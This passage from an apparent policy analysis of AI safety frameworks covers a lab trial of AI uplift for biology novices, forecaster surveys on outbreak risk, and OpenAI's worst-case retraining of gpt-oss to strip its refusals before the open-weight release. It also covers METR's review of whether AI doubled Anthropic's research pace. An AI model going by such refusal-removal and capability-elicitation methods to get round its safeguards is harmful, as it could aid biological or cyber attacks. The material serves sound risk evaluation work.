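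The upper end of 2.62 falls just under Anthropic's limit of 2.8. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic's limit was a ratio of marks and the trial's figure is a ratio of people who finished. But a company that had set 2.8 as its limit for laboratory work could have used this trial to narrowly rule out a larger effect.

The trial was too small to detect moderate effects reliably. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, given how few of the internet group succeeded. A doubling would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have meant about 17% finishing.

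The choice of main outcome caused much of this trouble. Someone building a virus has to succeed at every stage, so completing all three tasks is the outcome closest to the danger. It is also the rarest, because the chance of finishing is the product of three chances, two of them below 20%. Single tasks and steps provide more data, but Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that they are less direct proxies for building a virus. The pilot tests had not shown how hard novices would find the work.

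### Clumsy hands or bad advice

How long the result stays useful depends on why the models helped so little. If the novices lacked manual skill, which is hard to teach through text, a better model may not help much more. If the models gave bad advice, the next generation could help more.

Hong and colleagues found that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that novices needed to watch somebody do the work. People who used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. In the cloning task, the models themselves often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

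A later study of the transcripts suggests that bad advice mattered more than it first appeared. Before doing any cloning at the bench, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, so bench skill looked like the main barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong fragments, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. If those 29 are the proper comparison, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41% instead of 21%.

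Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some of the others might have failed in the lab anyway. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the 2025 models had performed poorly on badly written questions, which novices tend to ask. Both findings suggest that a repeat of the trial could show more uplift.

Computer-based tests had already produced very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on biology problems that required no laboratory. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they used several of the same models as Active Site's participants. The models working alone often beat the novices they were helping, so here too people did not get the most out of them. A decision-maker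 with only the computer-based figure would probably have overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory in 2025.

### What the forecasters expected

The survey covered 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, although a group of 17 is too small to prove that they forecast worse. Without these recorded predictions, readers could easily have called the result obvious afterwards.

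The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. An outbreak counted if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

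That is a small revision for a result that surprised most of them, but it makes sense. An outbreak also requires either somebody with the intention, materials and opportunity to cause it or an accident in a laboratory full of trained staff, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about either. The forecasters cut their estimates of novices' ability to complete a full virus-building procedure by much more. Their estimates of the risk also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the new information, but the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement the trial produced.

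Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026, with the same design and newer models. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it rose to 1.3%, and if only 5% did, it was 0.3%.

These answers serve the same purpose as a decision rule in a trial with a named decision. A completion rate means little to a minister or a company board, but they can weigh a change in the probability of a catastrophe against the drawbacks of acting. The forecasts lack only the level of risk at which somebody would act.

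The forecasters' answers are not entirely consistent, however. Before the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. A hypothetical success rate of 25% more than doubled that risk estimate, even though it was close to what forecasters expected. This may partly be because the hypothetical had fewer successes without AI, and so a larger uplift. Forecasters may also have responded to the rising sequence of numbers they were shown, which would make their hypothetical estimates less reliable.

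In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert raised their estimate of the yearly risk of a similar epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a question-based test of laboratory troubleshooting. The 1.5% estimate is slightly higher than the later panel's estimate for a laboratory trial in which half of the participants succeed. The panels and questions differed, but the comparison suggests that experts had been inferring a great deal of practical ability from high test scores.

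### Adding an action threshold

Suppose a government would require stronger safeguards if the outbreak risk for the year rose above an action threshold of 0.5%. The 2025 trial would not have changed its decision, because the median estimate was 0.3% before the results and 0.2% after them. With a threshold of 0.25%, the same fall would have justified not requiring the stronger safeguards.

A repeat of the trial could push the estimate over the 0.5% threshold. If the forecasters' estimates rise in a straight line between success rates of 5% and 25%, this would happen when about 15% of the AI group succeed.

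| Success with AI in a repeat | Median estimate of outbreak risk | Decision with a 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | No new safeguards |
| 15% (interpolated) | 0.5% | Result threshold |
| 25% | 0.7% | Stronger safeguards |
| 50% | 1.3% | Stronger safeguards |

The forecasters did not expect a repeat to get that far. For a 2026 repeat, their median prediction was 7%, and half of the predictions were between 6% and 7.5%. For a 2030 repeat, the median was 11%, and only the highest quarter of predictions reached 15% or more. Based on these forecasts, the most likely outcome of a 2026 repeat is that the government carries on as before.

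The repeat may still be worth paying for, because its value comes from the unlikely results. The published ranges show only how the forecasters' best guesses differed, so they don't give the chance of a surprise. A forecaster whose best guess is 7% might still see a 5% chance that a quarter of the AI group succeed. The safeguards are worth exactly their cost at the action threshold of 0.5%, so at 0.7% they are worth more than their cost by 0.2% of the harm from an outbreak. If the harm is $1 trillion, that gain is $2 billion, and a 5% chance of it is worth $100 million. The first trial cost $1.9 million, so a repeat at that price would be worth paying for even if the chance of such a result were only one in 1,000.

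The calculation assumes that the forecasters' answers are right, that the safeguards work and that the government would act. The second has some support. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, forecasters considered scenarios in which AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza. They thought two measures together, one of which was screening customers and orders for suspicious requests, would bring the risk back close to its starting level. The third is weaker, because no government has adopted a threshold of this kind.

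The repeat would also be worth much less to some forecasters than the median suggests. A forecaster who started at 1% would already want the safeguards, and one who started at 0.005% would want them only after a hundredfold increase. Almost no plausible result would change either one's mind.

A government that wanted to use the 15% threshold should also pay for a larger trial. By the standard used to plan the first trial, a repeat would need about 150 people in each group, twice as many as before, to have a 90% chance of telling 15% from 5%. A trial of the old size could easily miss an effect that ought to change the decision.

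### A trial slower than the models

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, wrote in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that people able to organise such a trial were harder to find than the money. The trial took a team of four more than a year. Its $1.9 million cost lies between his figures for two well-known sets of biology questions, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A question set is cheap to run again on a new model, but it loses much of its value once models outscore the experts, as they did on most sets by 2025.

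A bigger problem was that the trial finished too late to inform the release of any model in it. Righetti writes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Hong and colleagues dated their paper 18 February 2026, almost nine months after the launch of Claude Opus 4. Four new frontier models launched while Active Site's participants were at work. The AI group received OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The trial also could not have shown whether any particular model was safe to release, because participants switched freely between models.

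Righetti therefore proposes running such trials about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that companies apply to each release, to check whether the quick tests are still informative about real laboratory work. Decisions about releasing a particular model cannot wait for eight weeks of laboratory work. The trials would instead inform the recurring decision about whether the usual tests and safeguards are still good enough, for which an answer that arrives a few months late is still useful. Because most of the costs are fixed, adding another model to a trial is cheap.

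The proposal depends on being able to tighten safeguards after a release, which a company can do if it runs the model on its own computers. Righetti thinks a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He accepts that the argument fails if nobody can take the release back, or if too much could go wrong before the next trial.

He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Classifiers for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and early use reveals how often they block legitimate scientists. A company therefore needs one trigger for starting work on safeguards and a later one for requiring that they work reliably. Anthropic had followed much the same reasoning before it launched Opus 4.

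### Whether novices are the right people to test

The trial measured help for beginners, but trained biologists may get more from the same model. They can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next, and Hong and colleagues suggest this could explain why AI has helped professional researchers more than it helped their participants. Models will probably help many trained people past a single obstacle long before they can take a beginner through an entire procedure. If so, a capability threshold based on novices gives a late warning. Past attackers also had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had graduate scientists among its members, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

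Novices are worth testing because there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder if they had the means. A country of 300 million people then contains 300 such people, while its 200,000 most highly trained biologists contain, on average, 0.2. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, a trained attacker would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as an untrained one. That is plausible only if novices almost always fail, which would no longer be true if AI gave them even a modest chance. Measuring AI's help to experts is therefore more urgent as long as novices' chance of success in a realistic attempt remains close to zero. Active Site's trial cannot show how close it is, because participants received the equipment and materials, worked on some simplified tasks and did not have to join the steps into a complete procedure.

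The decisions also increasingly concern expert-level work. By 2026, Anthropic's hardest judgement was whether a model could substitute for a leading specialist, and a trial of undergraduates provides almost no evidence about that. Righetti expects expert trials to be much harder to run. Experts are scarce, success is difficult to define when the task is to design something new, and the work could be dangerous enough to need closer oversight. Experts also differ widely in experience, so two small groups may be unequal from the start. One remedy is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and compare that person's two results.

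Active Site has said it wants to repeat the trial and extend the method to people such as PhD students, but no repeat seems to have appeared by late 2026. In September, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still relied on the 2025 trial for its evidence on novices in the laboratory, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater uplift as something future studies might find. *Active Site*, a page by the research training programme MATS, lists help for experts among the areas Active Site is "considering". Active Site's undated job advertisement *Molecular Biology Associate* is for experienced people to assemble DNA independently with AI tools such as Claude Code, which may point to a study of more skilled users.

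## OpenAI's worst-case tests before releasing open model weights

A laboratory trial after a model's release makes sense only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards. A developer can no longer do this once it publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, it retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it and tested the result.

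### Why an open release needs a different test

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), once OpenAI releases a model's weights, determined attackers can train the model further to stop it refusing requests or to make it better at causing harm, and OpenAI can't add safeguards or withdraw access. Any test that might change the decision to release therefore has to finish beforehand.

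The test also has to cover versions of the model that others could make after its release. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this refusal rate describes only the version the developer released. A short round of extra training brought gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making it less capable, so its original refusal rate is a poor guide to how a determined attacker's copy would behave.

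Irreversibility also lowers the probability of danger at which caution is worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, a dangerous model does 100 units of harm and caution does 5. Suppose the model's harm builds up evenly over two years. If a company hosts the model itself and notices the danger after three months, the model has done 12.5 units of harm and adding safeguards then does another 5, for a total of 17.5. Caution at launch is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 5/17.5, or 29%. If the weights are public, a dangerous model does the full 100 units, so the action threshold is 5%, assuming that holding the weights back also does 5 units of harm. It may do much more, since open models have many legitimate uses, and the threshold would rise accordingly.

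### The retrained model

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. OpenAI did not release either version.

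OpenAI wanted to know whether the retrained gpt-oss model reached the level that its Preparedness Framework calls "High". In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compared the model with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High. To find out whether gpt-oss was more capable than the models people could already download, it also tested three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

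The table gives the biology scores as percentages. The expert figure is a rough baseline for the first test and the score of an expert at the 80th percentile for the other three.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss | Best other open model | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | 72 | 77 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72 | 20 |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 76 | 75 (Kimi K2) | 77 | 63 |
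| Errors in published lab protocols | 28 | 24 (DeepSeek) | 39 | 54 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 26 | 18 (DeepSeek) | 32 | 36 |

The paper and the model card differ on whether gpt-oss or o3 was slightly ahead on laboratory know-how. The difference hardly matters, because both models beat the experts on the first two tests and did worse than them on the two about protocols. The case that gpt-oss was below High in biology therefore depends mostly on its weakness at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

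That evidence is stronger for the published protocols, where the gap to the experts is 26 points. The test on unpublished protocols has only 52 questions, so the 95% margin of error on a score of 26% could be as large as 12 points, enough to reach the experts' 36%. SecureBio helped run four other tests, on which the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average.

The extra training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. The retrained model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and no model could break through any of five simulated networks unaided. The retrained model typically failed because it managed time poorly or gave up too early, problems that training on hacking puzzles may not fix.

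OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings "contributed to our decision" to release the weights, as did threat models, available safeguards and other considerations.

### Four possible answers

Together, the two comparisons outline a decision rule. One is an absolute test, which compares the model with a fixed level of ability, and the other is a test of marginal risk, which compares it with whatever is already available. OpenAI did not publish what it would have done with each combination of results, but the tests suggest the following.

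| Reaches High after retraining? | Clearly beats existing open models? | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Release (OpenAI's finding) |
| No | Yes | Weigh the added risk against the benefits |
| Yes | No | The two tests conflict |
| Yes | Yes | Keep the weights private |

The decision is hard when a model reaches High but is no better than its open rivals. Keeping it private would prevent little harm, because an attacker could download a rival instead. But the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from highly capable models, and an attacker can strip most safeguards from public weights. A complete decision rule would need to state which consideration takes priority.

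The published rule is also incomplete. METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers of the method, asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High. OpenAI first answered that it made such judgements through a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Private preregistration may discipline the company, but outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI also never stated how large a lead over other open models would count as significant.

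In the week it released gpt-oss, OpenAI also launched GPT-5 and treated it as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. GPT-5 was a closed model, so caution meant adding safeguards, whereas the same caution with gpt-oss would have meant not releasing it. Because an open release is irreversible, it calls for a presumption at least as strict as the one applied to GPT-5, but without the thresholds nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether gpt-oss got one.

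### Whether outsiders could do better

The value of a worst-case test depends on how close the testers get to the worst case. OpenAI had advantages that few attackers could match, including its own training software, specialist biology data and staff who had built the model. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their software tools simple. They also did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

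The outside review was limited in scope. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it acted on 11 of the 22 it received. METR notes that nobody asked it about an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate purposes and publish the new weights, which others could then misuse.

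Some evidence suggests that more effort of the same kind would not have helped much. Letting the model answer many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its biology scores. In cybersecurity, none of the additional methods added more than four percentage points. By one extrapolation, the model would have needed 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would struggle to do so on a monitored live system.

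These results cover only the training methods of 2025, but the weights will remain available permanently. The best reply is that better methods would also work on newer open models, and an attacker in 2027 will probably start from one of those. Improvements in technique therefore add less to the danger from gpt-oss than they seem to. But this reply relies on the marginal test instead of the absolute one, and it does not reduce the concern about open models in general.

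### Who chose the comparison models

OpenAI chose the models it compared gpt-oss against. At first it mainly used DeepSeek R1-0528, then it added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out partway through the testing. It then concluded that these two were so advanced that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the frontier of open models.

Adding Kimi K2 and another model to the comparison made less difference than that suggests. Against DeepSeek alone, the retrained gpt-oss led on three of the four tests in the table, by 4 to 7 points. Including Kimi K2 reduced the lead on laboratory know-how from 7 points to 1, but neither added model narrowed the lead on either protocol test. On unpublished protocols, even the ordinary gpt-oss did better than all three rivals by a statistically significant margin. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability,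 which is a more cautious conclusion than the model card's.

In OpenAI's defence, anyone could download Kimi K2 by August 2025, so leaving it out would have exaggerated the effect of the release. The comparison was also biased towards finding a larger effect, because OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser and tested the three rivals without either. Retraining the rivals as well would have been fairer, but Wallace and colleagues did not have the capacity to do it for every model. An easy improvement would be to choose the selection method before testing, for instance by committing to use the three highest-scoring open models on a named public index two weeks before launch. The developer could then include new models without deciding case by case which ones counted.

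### Many small increases

The most serious objection to a marginal-risk test is that small increases add up, which is also Wei's objection to comparing each model with its predecessor. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores no more than 3 points above the best existing open model. Nine such releases could raise the best open score on published protocols from 28% to 55%, just above the experts' score, even though each developer could show that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or beyond in this way.

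They address this by also using the absolute test. The High threshold does not move when a rival publishes a stronger model, so a developer that refuses to publish models above it cannot contribute to the escalation past that point. This works only if the absolute test overrides the marginal test in the hard case in the table, and only for developers that apply it. Once any developer publishes a model above High, every later model of similar ability passes the marginal test.

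Whether marginal risk is the right measure depends on who is deciding. A company considering one release needs to know how much risk it adds, so today's open models are the correct baseline. A government considering rules for all open releases needs to know the total risk, measured against a fixed baseline such as the internet-only control groups in Anthropic's planning trial and Active Site's laboratory trial. It could repeat such a trial each year with the best open model to measure the accumulated effect, which release-by-release comparisons miss. Some researchers and officials want stricter rules for irreversible releases, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in mid-2026 and decided against it.

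### Open models since gpt-oss

Developers have kept releasing open models in 2026. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 among the key ones published between February and August. For several open models, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index to when the open model's weights came out. This lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla puts the typical lag at a little over four months.

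The lag between open and closed models has not clearly shrunk since Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, but closed models have become much more capable and open ones have followed. In August 2025, OpenAI used o3, a model below High, as its point of comparison, and it treated GPT-5 as High that same month. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo outperforms the much later GPT-5.5 on a private set of tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, though these are not biology tests. Still, a developer that repeated OpenAI's experiment on a leading open model today might well find that the two tests conflict, because it could not rule out High but the release would add little to what people could already download.

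Open models may catch up with closed ones in cybersecurity after a delay. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates for Epoch AI that the best open model on such tasks, GLM-5.3, trails closed models by six to seven months. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's Astra model at "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. If the lag holds, an open model will match Astra around March or April 2027.

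*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which describes OpenAI's method, appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Both *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cite it. Published cases of developers repeating the test are much harder to find. OpenAI's next open release, gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, was a version of gpt-oss for classifying content, and OpenAI compared it with the original on baseline safety tests. A new worst-case test would have added little, since an attacker could already download the original. That reason does not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo, each of which was more capable than gpt-oss when its developer published the weights.

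## Measuring whether AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic

While OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss concerned what a model could do, Anthropic also has a threshold for how fast its models improve. AI now does much of the work of building new AI. If this brings stronger models sooner, the other dangers in a safety framework also come sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Anthropic set the threshold at double the normal pace of progress, with AI responsible for a substantial part of the increase, but did not specify how to measure the pace. METR's estimates in 2026 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the analysis.

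### What has to double

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. For the second, it must also be plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automated research, rather than from more staff or computing power, and that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

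The new rate has to be double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. In its example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the pace, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. If AI sped up only the software side of research, computing power would still triple, so efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of efficiency gains in one. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

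Version 3.0, from February, set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could refer either to progress or to researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress, and said the rewording did not significantly change the policy's substance. But version 3.4 no longer names the years to measure against, so an evaluator has to decide when AI's help with research became significant.

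### A survey with no low answer

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

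The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that this answer only places the chance between 0% and 50%. An employee who thought it was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. When the possible harm is a catastrophe, a company may want to act at a probability of a few per cent, so even a unanimous "unlikely" would not have shown whether it should act.

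Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Because Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied more risk, the follow-up was likely to lower the total. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, since the main question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

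METR's most important objection was to the survey's question, which asked about replacing staff even though Anthropic's policy already had a threshold for the pace of progress. Progress could speed up enormously without any model replacing a whole researcher, if AI took over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. It recommended larger surveys with more neutral wording and finer-grained answers. It also suggested tracking direct measures such as algorithmic efficiency, the amount of computing power needed for a given level of ability.

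### Why self-reported speed-ups mislead

METR had reason to distrust such surveys. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. The developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but according to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

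The trial used tools from early 2025 that are long out of date, so it provides almost no evidence of how much AI helps programmers now. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but it failed to give a reliable answer, for reasons explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They were probably the people AI helped most, so their absence would have made its benefit look smaller. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who applied, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The raw results contained some evidence of a speed-up. Becker and colleagues think developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but they consider their data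 very weak evidence of how much faster.

Estimates from inside Anthropic were much higher. In one of the company's system cards, discussed in the forum thread *wunan's Shortform*, heavy users of a model reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean above 3. Participants in the thread suspected these figures were inflated, partly because of METR's first trial. Even accurate figures would not answer the question in the policy, because research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making staff 4 times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. It estimates that the real speed-up for staff was about 1.55 times.

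Counting code doesn't rely on self-reports, but it has a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if each line was as useful as before, researchers were more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic could still be below its threshold.

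### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of accelerating automated research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

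METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, which gave it an honest reason for the public wording. But it also wrote, in a sentence the public did not see, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that the acceleration was 1.97 by one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

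METR was right about this. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. A reader of the public version would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had measured the pace and found it safely below the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

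The word "expect" also makes it hard to explain why Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed in August. A forecast alone was enough to cross it, and Anthropic already had a central estimate just below 2 and models that were still improving. The policy does not state how far ahead the company should look, but if it had looked a few months ahead, it might well have declared the threshold crossed.

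### Eleven weeks inside the company

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

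The main public measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. METR compared the rate at which scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with the rate afterwards. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

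METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and said this estimate was substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

The 80% share matters because one of the policy's baselines is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and other factors caused a fifth of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.18, and the measured pace would be only about 1.6 times that. With the same 80% share, the measured pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate to be double the pace without AI.

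The answer also depends on which developers' models are counted. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The policy refers to the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" and does not specify whether this means Anthropic's progress or the whole industry's.

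A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that AI agents may have contributed little to Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025, so its acceleration may be the same one-off gain from the same training method, a year later. If OpenAI's pace after 2024 is the right baseline for "the fastest rate of extended progress", Anthropic has sped up only a little.

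METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the two accounts are partly compatible, but they lead to different predictions. Anthropic's pace should stay at the new level if the gain was a one-off from a training method, as OpenAI's did, but should keep rising if ever better models are automating research. A year of data is too little to tell which is happening.

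The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. With only public models, one could still argue that scores had jumped once, when the large Claude Mythos models arrived, and otherwise risen at the old rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph and concluded that METR had ruled out a jump alone, but that a jump followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well.

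| Choice of analysis | Acceleration | Reaches 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, central estimate | 1.9 | No |
| Same, lower end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | No |
| Same, upper end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | Yes |
| Same, against the estimated pace without AI | About 1.6 | No |
| Before adding the latest internal models | About 1.7 | No |
| Allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 | No |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | No |
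| METR's lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | No |
| METR's highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | Yes |
| One indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | No |

Most of the choices give a figure below 2. That majority doesn't settle whether the pace had doubled, because some choices fit the policy better than others and none of them includes METR's unpublished evidence. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who read the same report alongside the policy and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but describes the study as her colleagues' work.

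### What a usable rule would have fixed

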